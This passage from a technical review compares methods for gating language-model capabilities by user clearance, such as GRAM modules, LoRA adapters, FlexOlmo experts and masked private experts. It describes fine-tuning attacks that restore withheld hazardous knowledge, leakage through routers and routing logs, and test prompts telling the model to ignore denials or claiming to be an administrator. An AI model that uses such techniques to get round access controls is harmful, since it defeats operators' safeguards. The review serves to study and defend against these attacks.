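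| LoRA branches | Freezes the base and trains an adapter for each domain | 1 | About 1.25 |
| MaxEnt | Suppresses the withheld domains in a copy of a finished model | 1 | 5 |
| GRAM | Switches modules on or off in one model | 1 | About 1.25 |

Every method except filtering is designed to use the compute of one training run. A GRAM model is slightly larger than the baseline when a module is on, so Roland and colleagues shortened its training to compensate. Each branch likewise uses some of the compute that would otherwise go to the base. Filtering would take 16 training runs to cover all 16 profiles.

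On Simple Stories they also tested DEMix, which has no core MLP. GRAM used a p_as of 0.3 and a p_cr of 0.5. The compute ratios, averaged over three runs, were:

| Method | Core topics | Permitted topics | Withheld topics | Withheld topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA branches | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
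| Full branches | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM and filtering are within each other's error ranges in every column. The branches score lower on withheld topics, but also on core topics, probably because their base models had less training. MaxEnt removed the least, and a short round of fine-tuning restored almost all of it. DEMix failed because each restricted MLP had to learn basic English from its own small share of the stories.

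Sample stories show a similar effect. One prompt described a boy called Samuel who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise outside his home. With the alien module on, GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, the story was still coherent but had no aliens, and Samuel instead saw tiny robots working in the fields.

Roland and colleagues then increased the number of restricted topics from four to 20, keeping their combined share of the training text at 20%. Scores stayed at about 0.88 for core topics and 0.90 for permitted ones, while scores for withheld topics ranged from 0.65 to 0.74. The withheld-topic scores rose slightly with the number of topics because each module had less text to learn from.

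### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

Children's stories have simple topics and a small vocabulary, so Roland and colleagues ran a more realistic test with 800-million-parameter models. They trained the models on 16 billion tokens of core text, mostly educational web pages and code, and about 40 million tokens for each of the four restricted domains. The virology text was research papers from Europe PMC, a biomedical archive. The cybersecurity module also covered operating systems and computer networks.

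The core included 160 million tokens of general scientific papers. Without these, a model might predict virology papers badly only because it had not learned the layout of a scientific paper, and the test would then overstate how much virology the operator had withheld.

GRAM and the LoRA branches both performed close to the filtered models on core text, permitted domains and withheld domains. With the virology module on, GRAM's compute ratio on virology was about 0.98, compared with 0.95 for LoRA with its virology adapter. GRAM and LoRA resisted fine-tuning about as well as the filtered models, whereas fine-tuning restored most of what MaxEnt had removed. Full branches performed about as well as GRAM but needed a complete copy of the model for each profile.

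Some example sentences suggest that the modules hold specialised knowledge and little general language. In a sentence about nuclear fission, switching off the nuclear module made words such as "fission" and "scission" much harder to predict but barely affected grammatical words. These sentences are weaker evidence than the average scores because Roland and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

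### Why LoRA keeps up

The base model under the LoRA adapters trains only on core text. With the adapters off, it is a filtered model, so with enough training it should score like one on withheld domains. It remains unclear whether a small adapter can learn the restricted domain afterwards. Here the adapter had only 40 million tokens to learn from and as many parameters as a GRAM module. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions favour LoRA and that it might fall behind with more restricted text or longer fine-tuning.

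They also tested whether the module's shape matters. In 100-million-parameter models, they trained GRAM with LoRA adapters instead of small MLPs, and trained branches with small MLPs instead of adapters. Changing the shape had little effect, less than changing the training procedure did.

In an earlier conference abstract, Roland and colleagues reported that the method preserved capabilities better than LoRA. The method then had another name and had been scaled only to two billion parameters. In their July post, they describe LoRA with an optimised data mix as a strong baseline that performs similarly to the method.

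For protecting secrets, LoRA branches have an advantage that these scores don't measure. If the labels are correct, restricted text never influences the base, and each adapter learns only from core text and its own domain. The base with one adapter therefore satisfies non-interference, unlike GRAM with its recommended settings.

### Several modules at once

A virologist who also works on laboratory software might need two modules at once. Except in the experiment with missing labels, GRAM never trains with more than one module on, so combinations could have failed. Roland and colleagues compared a model with only the virology module on to the same model with all four on, and GRAM's virology score stayed the same. Switching on all four LoRA adapters made scores worse in every category, including core text.

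It is not yet clear why GRAM does better than the LoRA adapters. One possible reason is that GRAM's modules sometimes run on core text during training, which may teach them not to disturb text outside their own domain. But half of the batches used to train the LoRA adapters were also core text, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Roland and colleagues also report results for only six of the 16 profiles: the core alone, the core with each single module, and the core with all four modules. The other ten, with two or three modules on, would be common in a company where people have overlapping clearances.

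### Half of the labels missing

All the results so far assume that every restricted document has a correct label. Roland and colleagues also trained 400-million-parameter models after removing the labels from half the data. For filtering and LoRA, they treated unlabelled text as core text, so the core learned whatever virology it contained. For GRAM, they ran and updated the core and all four modules on every unlabelled batch, relying on absorption to draw most of the unlabelled virology into the virology module.

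With all the modules off, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the restricted domains, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. It did slightly worse than filtering on core text, at 0.96 against 0.99. To get this result, Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from 10% to 1.25% of the baseline MLP's size, and the core MLP to 95%.

This is the strongest evidence for choosing GRAM over LoRA, but it does not show that each subject went to the right module. Roland and colleagues write that unrelated modules learn far less from a text than the relevant one. They support this with the large drop in performance after deleting the modules, but they deleted all four together. Since every module learned from every unlabelled batch, some knowledge of virology could have ended up in the nuclear physics module, and a user cleared only for nuclear physics would then have access to it. Testing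 each module separately on the other three domains would show whether this happened.

The missing labels were also unrelated to the content of the documents. A real classifier would more often miss particular kinds of text, such as virology written in unusual terms, and a module might have trouble absorbing those same kinds. Roland and colleagues list this as a question for future research. They also caution that the results on missing labels and on combining modules come from two isolated experiments and may not hold in general.

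### From 50 million to five billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to five billion parameters, using more training text for larger models. They tested the profile with access to virology only. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to the filtered model at every size. For all three methods, the compute ratio on withheld domains fell as the models grew, so the larger models were further behind a baseline of the same size.

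A small model's progress on a specialised subject may come mostly from learning general language, which core text teaches as well as specialised text does. A larger model has already learned most of the general language, so its further progress depends more on the specialised text.

Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the withheld subjects in absolute terms, and that the ratio falls because the baseline improves even more. A developer worried about misuse needs to know what a model can do without its module, which the compute ratio alone doesn't measure.

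Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but the attack used the same amount of data at every size while the models and their training data grew. For each withheld domain, it used 512 passages containing about half a million tokens. This was equivalent to about 22% of the virology text used to train the smallest baseline, but only 0.2% for the largest. Part of the improvement therefore reflects the attack's small size relative to the training data. The improvement would still matter against an attacker with little data.

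The five-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology with its module on. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in the training code. Large models process each batch in several pieces and add up the gradients before changing any weights. In the smaller GRAM runs, all the pieces followed the same routing rule. This weakened the modules, so they compensated by using restricted text three or four times as often. In the largest run, they fixed the problem by letting each piece follow its own rule, but kept the extra restricted text.

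A check at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. With restricted text at its normal frequency, the new code raised GRAM's score on permitted domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed its score on withheld domains. The virology result at five billion parameters is therefore not evidence that modules improve with size, and some of GRAM's earlier scores on permitted domains are probably too low. The check, like the comparisons at two and five billion parameters, used a single run of each version.

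### What a determined user could recover

Roland and colleagues made the fine-tuning attack thorough for its size, allowing up to 200 passes over the half-million tokens and keeping the best result. They still describe it as a model of a limited adversary and expect that more data or computation would partly restore withheld capabilities, even in filtered models. It may be possible to achieve stronger resistance than filtering provides, since Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made medical knowledge much harder to restore by also suppressing it during pretraining.

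All the GRAM results measure how well a model predicts text. A model that predicts virology papers poorly might still answer a dangerous question correctly, and one that predicts them well might be of little practical help. Roland and colleagues tested only pretrained models, which continue text and have not learned to follow instructions. Developers normally train a model further on example answers before releasing it, and that training could strengthen or weaken the separation.

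Jin and colleagues tested both of these points in October 2026 on a related design, the removable experts that they added to finished mixture-of-experts models. Their unlearning step after removing the experts was a light version of RMU. They then trained the models on 250 million tokens of example instructions and answers, leaving out the life sciences. These are the scores for one of their models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing earns 25%:

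| Version of the model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| With the removable experts | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Experts present during training, then removed | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Experts removed before training | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Original treated with RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |

The two middle results suggest that a developer should keep the modules in place during instruction training and remove them afterwards. The router still sends biology-related text to the removable experts during this training, so removing them also removes much of what the model relearns.

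The fourth row is closer to what could happen after an open release. Someone who downloads the model without its experts can fine-tune only what is in the file. In this test, ordinary instruction training restored about 60% of the accuracy lost in the removal, although the examples contained no life science. The model's final score was almost the same as the 62.9% it had scored after Jin and colleagues removed the experts and before they applied RMU. On a second model, Intern-S2, the two scores were 64.6% and 64.3%. Instruction training seems to have undone the unlearning step on these two models, but not the effect of removing the experts. On a third model, Gemma 4, it restored less.

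GRAM might hold up better, because it limits what the core learns about restricted subjects from the start and so needs no unlearning step. Nobody has published the same test for it. Whether it holds up matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them freely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named open-weight models in July 2026 as a promising use for this research.

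## Can separately trained experts be switched on according to a user's clearance?

GRAM trains its core and modules together, and at its recommended settings restricted text also changes the core. A stricter approach freezes a finished public model and trains a separate expert on each body of restricted data. For each request, the operator then has to choose among the permitted experts and combine their predictions. Both steps can leak information about restricted data, even if no restricted expert runs.

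In 2023, Tiwari and colleagues worked out how to prevent this. In their design, each security domain has one expert, which is a set of small adapters trained only on that domain's data. One adapter sits in front of the MLP in every transformer block. For each request, a gating function selects a few permitted experts that suit the text, three by default. An aggregation step then merges their predictions into one. To satisfy non-interference, gating and aggregation can use only information from domains the user may access.

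### How a router leaks

In an ordinary mixture of experts, the router learns from all the training data. A simple way to add permissions would be to keep that router and block the restricted experts. Suppose a company has one expert each for its handbook, its wiki and its payroll records, and the router gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the word "Rivera". An engineer may not use the payroll expert, so the system blocks it and answers using the handbook and wiki experts, with their probabilities rescaled to 0.625 and 0.375.

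Now the router trains on one more payroll record that mentions Rivera. The router computes a score for each expert and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score. To make the payroll expert more probable, training raises its score and lowers the others in proportion to their current probabilities. With a step size of 1, the handbook's score falls by 0.5 and the wiki's by 0.3. The engineer's mix is now about 58% handbook and 42% wiki. The payroll record therefore changed the engineer's answer, even though the payroll expert did not run before or after the training step.

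Tiwari and colleagues avoid this by not training a router and instead using a gating function that measures how similar the user's text is to each domain. BERT, a public language model that turns text into vectors, produces one average vector for each domain in advance and another for the start of the user's text. The function ranks the permitted domains by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It then adds 0.4 times each domain's share of the training samples, because experts with more data tend to predict better.

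Even this bonus would leak information if the company counted restricted samples when calculating the shares. Suppose the handbook has 2,000 samples and a similarity of 0.65, and the wiki has 6,000 samples and a similarity of 0.50. If the company counts only these two domains, their shares are 0.25 and 0.75, and the wiki scores higher, 0.80 to 0.75. If it also counted 8,000 restricted payroll samples, both shares would halve and the handbook would score higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The choice of expert would then depend on the size of the payroll records. Tiwari and colleagues therefore calculate the shares from permitted samples alone.

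If the user says which domain the text belongs to, a simpler function looks up which permitted experts did best on held-out text from that domain. It returns an error if the user names a forbidden domain. A faster function, meant for very large numbers of domains, sorts similar domains into clusters in advance and searches only the nearest cluster. It recalculates each cluster's centre from the permitted domains, which Tiwari and colleagues consider enough for non-interference, but the clusters themselves are formed from all the domains. A change to the payroll records could therefore put the handbook and the wiki in different clusters, and the engineer's request would then use only one of them. The slower function avoids this problem and was slightly more accurate in their tests. It adds no noticeable delay with up to tens of thousands of domains.

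The aggregation step weights each chosen expert by how well it has predicted the user's text so far, a method borrowed from DEMix. If the handbook expert gave that text four times the probability that the wiki expert did, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If they then give the next word, "leave", probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26. This calculation needs no training and involves only permitted experts. *DOMBA* (2024) instead describes taking the minimum of two models' probabilities, so a word is unlikely unless both models give it a high probability.

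### Fifty subreddits and 79 code repositories

Tiwari and colleagues tested the design on GPT-2, with 50 Reddit communities (subreddits) as security domains, and on OPT, an open model from Meta, with 79 GitHub repositories in five programming languages. They drew hundreds of random access policies, from one permitted domain up to all of them, and measured how far perplexity fell below that of the public model:

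| | Subreddits | Code repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Separate experts, all domains permitted | 38% | 44–62%, depending on the language |
| Unrestricted model, fine-tuned on everything | 48% | About 75% |

Neither row involves withheld data, so the gap between them comes mostly from training the experts separately and using only a few at a time. The small size of the experts explains little of it. On the five largest subreddits, adapters came within 0.1% of experts in which every weight could change.

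Perplexity fell by an average of 11.5% when the policy permitted only one subreddit. That average covers text from all 50 subreddits, most of which had little to do with the permitted one. Separate models fine-tuned for individual policies also did worse when the policy permitted few domains, so the weak result comes from the policies rather than the architecture.

In another test, Tiwari and colleagues withheld the expert for the subreddit that a text came from. When the policy permitted experts on enough other communities, the improvement was nearly as large as before, because those on similar communities made up for the missing one. Withholding a domain can therefore satisfy non-interference and still remove very little ability.

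The design adds at most 1.9% to the time it takes to generate text. In the worst case, 500 tokens took 10.6 seconds instead of 10.4. This figure is for three GPUs, each running one expert, so the computation roughly triples. Averaging the chosen experts' weights and running the resulting model once avoids the extra computation, but it reduced the maximum improvement on Reddit from 38% to 29%.

The accuracy and speed figures also come from different settings. The gating functions that work without a domain label used 10,000 tokens of sample text to choose the experts in the accuracy tests, but 100 in the speed test. Many of the subreddits were recognisable from as few as 128 tokens, but some needed about 8,000, which is much longer than a typical chatbot question. A short request without a label would therefore probably benefit less than the averages suggest.

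GPT-2 dates from 2019 and OPT from 2022, so these percentages are now mainly of historical interest. A current public model would predict ordinary Reddit comments and open-source code much better on its own, so adding experts would help less. But the argument for non-interference does not depend on which base model is used.

### Experts from owners who cannot share their data

In the design of Tiwari and colleagues, one company holds all the data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, considered organisations such as hospitals and publishers, which might contribute to a shared model but cannot hand over their records. EMO forms groups of experts by training them together on pooled data, whereas FlexOlmo gives each data owner one expert to train alone:

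1. A coordinator trains an ordinary model with seven billion parameters on public text and gives every owner a copy.
2. Each owner turns the copy into a mixture of two experts, both of which start with the public model's MLP weights.
3. The owner freezes one of them, the public expert, along with the attention layers, and trains the other on private data.
4. The owner sends back the new expert and its part of the router, but not the data.
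5. The coordinator places all the experts side by side in one model.

The shared public expert keeps the separately trained experts compatible. When Shi and colleagues removed this coordination and the router features built on it in a test with four experts, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

The router also has to be built without joint training. It has one row of numbers for each expert, and an expert's score for a token is the dot product of its row with the token's vector. Each owner's row starts as the average of vectors that represent the owner's documents, then trains alongside the owner's expert against a frozen public row. The coordinator stacks the rows to form the full router.

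Suppose a token scores 2.0 for the public expert, 2.6 for the maths expert and 1.7 for the code expert. The two owners never compared their experts, but both trained against the same public row, so their scores are on a common scale and maths ranks first. However, the maths row was trained only to distinguish mathematics from public text, so it might also score highly on code. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative number to each owner's score during training, so that the expert ranks first only on text that clearly belongs to it.

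The full model combines the public expert with seven others, trained on news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. Shi and colleagues assembled these seven datasets to stand in for private ones. Each expert was trained on 50 billion tokens. The full model has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for each token.

The combined model averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. None of the seven new experts matched the public model's average when used alone, so the gain came from combining them. Shi and colleagues report an average improvement of 41%, but the increase from 42.4 to 52.4 is 24%. More than a third of the gain came from mathematics, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5.

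A four-expert version of FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A mixture of experts trained without separating the data scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation, which covered only half the data, and 51.5 with twice the computation, which covered all of it. Keeping the data apart therefore did not lower the score at equal computation, but it did limit what additional computation could have achieved.

### What opting out removes

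The operator withdraws an owner's data by deleting that owner's expert and router row. If the coordinator only stacked the rows, nothing else in the model ever depended on that data, so the result is identical to a model the owner never contributed to and satisfies non-interference. The operator can also make the same deletion temporarily, for a single request, so seven optional experts would give 128 access profiles.

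However, the version that scored 52.4 includes an optional step. Each owner trains a small classifier to tell private documents from public ones, then uses it to find public documents that resemble the private collection. The coordinator tunes all the router rows together on these public documents. No private document leaves its owner, but each private collection affects every row by determining which public documents the router trains on. After the operator deletes the payroll expert, the rows for the handbook and the wiki still carry a slight influence from payroll. Strict separation requires skipping this step, which lowers the average score to 51.3. An operator could also repeat the tuning after each withdrawal, but not for every request.

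Shi and colleagues tested opting out by removing the news expert. News writing got worse and other tasks hardly changed. But the public model, which has no news expert, already scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model, so there were only a few points to lose. Mathematics would have been a more informative test, because the public model was very poor at it.

### Smaller experts and easier upgrades

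Two projects extended FlexOlmo in 2026. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reduced its memory use by storing only the difference between each owner's expert and the public one, approximated by a product of two thin matrices, as in LoRA. Six compressed experts and the public one together took 10.75 billion parameters instead of 33.27 billion, and the average score rose from 45.46 to 47.18.

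Part of that rise may come from Pirchert and colleagues choosing the size of the matrices based on the same tests on which they reported the scores. Even so, a large saving in memory with no clear loss makes it more practical to keep many restricted experts on one server. Reasoning tasks needed larger matrices than factual ones, so an operator could use small experts for collections of facts and larger ones for skills. The compression uses only the owner's expert and the public expert, so it doesn't mix data from different owners.

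The other project, *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026), did give up this separation. It applied the approach to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and use tools. Freezing the shared layers no longer worked. A tool-use expert scored 20.3 with the embeddings and output layer frozen, barely above the starting model's 19.6, because it could not learn the new tokens that mark a function call. It scored 46.4 when those layers could change. Reinforcement learning on mathematics made no progress until the attention layers could change too.

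Morrison and colleagues therefore let each expert's training run change the shared layers, then averaged the resulting layers. Suppose training on mathematics raises one attention weight by 0.04 and the other three runs leave it unchanged. Averaging raises that weight by 0.01 for every user, and deleting the maths expert does not reverse the increase. They also trained the router on a sample from all the domains, which leaks information in the way described above.

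The separate experts were meant to make models easier to update, and they did. With experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, the merged model scored 49.1 overall, compared with 50.5 for a model retrained from an earlier checkpoint on everything. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9 and changed no other category's score by more than two points. A team could therefore be allowed to update one expert without much risk to the rest.

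To preserve secrecy, an operator could build a separate model for each clearance by merging only the experts that the clearance permits. Each clearance would need its own copy of the shared layers, but merging takes little compute because it requires only averaging weights and briefly training the router. One such model, with just the general and maths experts, scored 57.9 on mathematics, slightly better than the full model.

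### A mask in front of the router

Policy-Masked Private Experts, a 2026 system by Huang and Singh, adds private experts to a frozen mixture-of-experts model. Their main test used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with about 30 billion parameters. They gave two of its layers 16 private experts each, with their own router, and trained these on 16 million tokens of tool-use examples.

At each of the two layers, the system adds a mask to the router's scores before it selects any experts:

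- For an authorised request, the mask adds 0 to private experts and −∞ to public ones.
- For any other request, it adds 0 to public experts and −∞ to private ones.

Permissions need to be applied before experts are selected. Suppose a layer uses the two highest-scoring experts, and two private experts score 3.0 and 2.4 while three public ones score 1.9, 1.1 and 0.4. If the system checked permissions after selection, it would select both private experts for an unauthorised request, and removing them would leave none. Subtracting a modest penalty from the private scores isn't safe either, since 3.0 less a penalty of 1 still exceeds every public score. Setting the private scores to −∞ prevents any private expert from being selected, however high its original score, and the two highest-scoring public experts run as they did in the original model.

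The original, frozen router scores the public experts, so private training data cannot change their ranking. This prevents the leak in the payroll example. An authorised request uses only private experts at these two layers and shares everything else in the model with unauthorised requests.

The server grants access only if a field outside the prompt has the Boolean value true. It denies access if the field is empty, its name is misspelled, or its value is the text "true" or the number 1. Each row of a mixed batch has its own permission, so one user's clearance cannot apply to another user's request in the same batch.

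Huang and Singh tested this with 64 scenarios. In some, the user ordered the model to ignore the denial or posed as an administrator. In others, the authorisation was missing or malformed, or the server tried to reuse a cache from an authorised request. The scenarios produced 56 authorised events and 96 denials, and no private expert ran in any of the denials. Separate counters attached to the private experts recorded 11,616 inputs, matching the routing logs.

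The prompt can't change the permission field, so clever wording shouldn't matter. The test mainly checks the code for mistakes, and the most useful cases for that are missing fields, mixed batches and reused caches. Zero failures out of 96 would be modest evidence about a filter that fails at random, because its true failure rate could still be around 3%.

### Whether the private experts were worth having

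An access rule is useful only if authorised users gain something from the experts behind it. The results varied widely:

| Test | Public model | Private experts on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 100 tasks similar to the training data | 56.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen, 75 new tasks that required a tool | 50.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen, 160 sealed problems with complex constraints | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 100 tasks similar to the training data | 9.0% | 36.0% |

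The 5.0-point gain on the first test came from solving five more tasks and losing none, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The 21.3-point gain on new tasks is much stronger evidence, and it was still 18.7 points when three other AI models judged the answers without knowing which system had produced them. The private experts showed no benefit on the sealed problems, which Huang and Singh opened only once. They solved 23, while the public model solved 24. The mask worked equally well in every test, so the differences between these results reflect what the experts had learned.

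For comparison, Huang and Singh trained a LoRA adapter on the same data, with almost the same number of parameters as the private experts. It scored 70.7% on the new tasks, about as well as the experts. They later put the adapter behind a permission switch and counted how often its parts ran. The parts still ran 1,225 times during denied requests, or 0.04% as often as during authorised ones.

The scores alone would not have revealed this. On the new tasks, the adapter scored 72.0% when authorised and 54.7% when denied, so the switch appeared to work. Huang and Singh don't identify the cause, and they limit the conclusion to their own implementation. A server that never loads the adapter for a denied request would not have this problem. The result is a good reason to count executions directly instead of inferring them from the model's behaviour.

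Comparing outputs can also wrongly suggest that a private expert ran. A denied request should give the same output as the original public model, since both use the same parameters. The outputs matched exactly in the sealed test and on DeepSeek. On the other two Qwen tests, they differed for 15 and 99 of 100 tasks, although no private expert ran. Huang and Singh attribute such differences to small numerical and scheduling effects when a server processes requests in different batches. Of the 75 tasks that required a tool, the model solved 38 in one run and 41 in the other with the same public parameters, a noticeable difference. An auditor who wants to confirm non-interference by comparing outputs would first need a server that gives repeatable results.

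### What each design has to trust

Security engineers use the term trusted computing base for all the components that have to work correctly for a guarantee to hold. None of these designs establishes absence. They differ on non-execution and training isolation, and in what they have to trust:

| Design | Non-execution | Training isolation | Main things to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues, without clusters | Yes, by design | Yes, by design | Domain labels, the user's access policy, the gating code |
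| FlexOlmo, router rows only stacked | Yes, once the expert is out | Yes, by design | The owners' training runs, the server that loads the experts |
| FlexOlmo with router tuning | Yes, once the expert is out | No, the other router rows change | The same |
| Morrison and colleagues | Yes, once the expert is out | No, the shared layers and router change | The same |
| Huang and Singh | Yes, confirmed by counters | Yes, confirmed by checksums | Identity and policy services, routing code, signed weights, separate caches |

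Huang and Singh assume that an attacker can write any prompt but cannot alter the weights, the server's program or the machine, so their guarantee covers only hosted services. They also leave out indirect clues such as response times. They tested only one level of private access, so it's unclear how the scheme would handle users with overlapping clearances.

In FlexOlmo, data owners keep their data but trust others with weights trained on it, and these weights can reveal some of the text. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the maths collection, gave each model the first 32 tokens of each document and sampled ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was nearly identical to the original. The extraction rate was 1.6% for a model trained only on the maths collection, 0.7% for FlexOlmo and 0.1% for a public model that had never trained on the collection.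 For sensitive records, they recommend that owners train with differential privacy.

The coordinator has to trust the owners as well. A careless or malicious owner could submit a router row with very large numbers, which would route other experts' tokens to that owner's expert. Stacking the rows does not detect this.

FlexOlmo has one advantage for a developer who wants to release the weights. If the coordinator only stacks the rows, the developer can leave a restricted expert out of the file, and the published parameters will contain no trace of its data.

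### Who may read the routing logs

To show that a restricted expert never ran, an operator needs records of which experts handled each request. These records are sensitive because they can reveal the request's text. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) reconstructed text using only the list of experts that each token used in gpt-oss-20b. This model has 24 layers and sends each token to four of 32 experts in every layer. They trained a second network on 100 million tokens of text paired with expert choices. It recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly in new 32-token passages.

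Such accuracy is possible because the choices carry far more information than is needed to identify a token. For each token, the model chooses four of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, and each layer has 35,960 possible combinations. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the choices contain at most 206 bits of information per token, whereas about 18 bits identify one token in the model's vocabulary. They conclude that operators should protect routing records as carefully as the text itself. Their attack used all 24 layers. A log of only the two layers with private experts would contain much less information, but they did not test how much text someone could recover from a partial record.

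Routing records can also help reveal which documents a model was trained on. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an outsider can tell which documents a company used to fine-tune a mixture-of-experts model. The outsider sees the model's output probabilities and routing records, and practises on similar models fine-tuned on other documents from the same field. For OLMoE fine-tuned on scientific papers, the outsider could identify 86.9% of the training papers from the output probabilities alone, while wrongly flagging 1% of other papers. Adding the routing records raised the share identified to 95.3%. It rose in all nine combinations of model and subject, by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points.

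Freezing the router during fine-tuning did not prevent this. Tan and colleagues found a gain of 9.0 points with the router frozen, about the same as when it could change. Fine-tuning alters the vectors that pass through the model, and even a frozen router responds to those changes.

In Huang and Singh's design, a denied request passes only through frozen public parameters, so its log holds no information about the private training data. An authorised request passes through the private experts, and its log could help someone work out which records trained them, so reading that log should require the same clearance as running the experts. If an auditor without clearance only needs to confirm that the restricted experts stayed off, the operator can provide a count of private executions for each denied request and leave out the individual expert choices.

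## Can small adapters carry permissions, and can several be combined?

A private expert can be as small as a LoRA adapter trained on one security domain. Of the ways to divide a model by permission, this takes the fewest resources. It works well for a user who needs one domain at a time, but users with several clearances are much harder to serve.

A LoRA layer computes Wx + BAx, where W is an m by n matrix, A is r by n, and B is m by r. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. The change can therefore have at most r independent directions, where r is the adapter's rank. The adapter has r(m + n) numbers, compared with mn in W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 64, that is 524,288 numbers, about 3% of the matrix.

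With one adapter per domain, the operator stores the public model once and retrains only the payroll adapter when a payroll record is added. Like the experts of Tiwari and colleagues, the adapters satisfy non-interference if each learns only from its own domain and restricted data doesn't affect which permitted adapters the server picks.

### One adapter for each group of documents

In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested an early version on pages from 21 websites, treating each site as a separate access group. They trained one adapter per site for each of four public models with about seven billion parameters each. For each request, a retriever compares the text with sample pages from every site and ranks the adapters. The system then excludes adapters the user may not use and applies the highest-ranked one left.

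Fleshman and colleagues tested this by giving the models the first half of a page and measuring perplexity on the second half. The adapters had trained on these pages, so the test measures how well they recall particular documents. With Llama-2, perplexity was 2.4 when the user had access to every adapter and 15.2 when the system withheld the one trained on that page's site. The researchers could also delete pages by removing them from the training data and retraining only the affected adapter, which raised Llama-2's perplexity on those pages from 1.8 to 11.9. Retraining one adapter took as little as one-eightieth of the compute needed to retrain on everything.

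They say an adapter is less than 0.1% of the size of the base model. However, they report using a rank of 64 on every linear layer, which for Llama-2 comes to about 160 million parameters, or 2.4% of the model. At that size, adapters for 50 domains would have slightly more parameters than the base model, but far fewer than 50 separate models would.

The retriever is the weak point for secrecy. Fleshman and colleagues fitted it on labelled samples from all the sites together, so it can leak in the same way as a router trained on all the data.

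### Permissioned LLMs

Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) defined what such a system should guarantee in *Permissioned LLMs*. In their terms, a domain affects a parameter if training on that domain's data changed it. A response is relevant to a user's domains if the model produced it with the parameters those domains affected, plus any that belong to no domain. Access control is correct if every response to every user is relevant to that user's domains.

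This definition is about which parameters the model uses, so an engineer can check it against execution logs. Non-interference is stricter because it also covers indirect influence, such as a retriever fitted on restricted pages. Jayaraman and colleagues avoid that problem by having the server look up the adapter from the user's credentials, which the user cannot change. They propose three ways to do this:

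| Mechanism | What the operator trains | What a user with several clearances gets |
|---|---|---|
| Activate | One adapter per domain | All the permitted adapters run, and the model averages their outputs |
| Merge | One adapter per domain | One adapter, made in advance by combining the weights of the permitted ones |
| Union | One adapter for each combination of domains that somebody holds | The adapter trained on exactly that combination |

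All three satisfy the definition. Union requires the most training, because each record has to appear in the training data for every combination that includes its domain. With ten domains, there are 45 possible pairs, and each domain belongs to nine of them.

### How to audit an adapter system

A proof about the design doesn't show that the software follows it, so Jayaraman and colleagues also describe an audit:

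1. The auditor logs in as a user cleared for payroll and asks a question about payroll.
2. The auditor logs in as a user who has no domains in common with the first and asks the same question.
3. The auditor scores both responses. The system passes if the scores differ by at least a chosen threshold.

They score the responses in two ways. The Utility Gap Index (UGI) is the average difference in response quality between the adapter for a domain and an adapter for another domain. If the model answers 55% of payroll questions correctly with the payroll adapter and 5% with the wiki adapter, the gap is 0.50. The Domain Distinguishability Index (DDI) uses membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a model was trained on a given text, for example by checking whether its loss on that text is unusually low. With the payroll adapter on, the auditor compares records from the payroll training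 data with records from another domain's training data. The main version of the DDI is the probability that a random payroll record looks more like training data than a random record from the other domain. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

Jayaraman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets:

- WMDP, with questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity (three domains)
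- GPQA, with graduate-level science questions (three domains)
- SimpleQA, with short factual questions (ten domains)
- RCV1, with Reuters news articles (four domains)
- PubMedQA, with medical research questions (ten domains)

With one domain active, one of the stronger attacks gave a DDI of at least 0.98 on the first four datasets for both models. On PubMedQA it gave 0.90 for Llama and 0.99 for Mistral. The baseline was a single adapter fine-tuned on all the domains, with the permitted domain named in the prompt. Its DDI was close to 0.5 and its UGI close to zero, so the instruction in the prompt had almost no effect.

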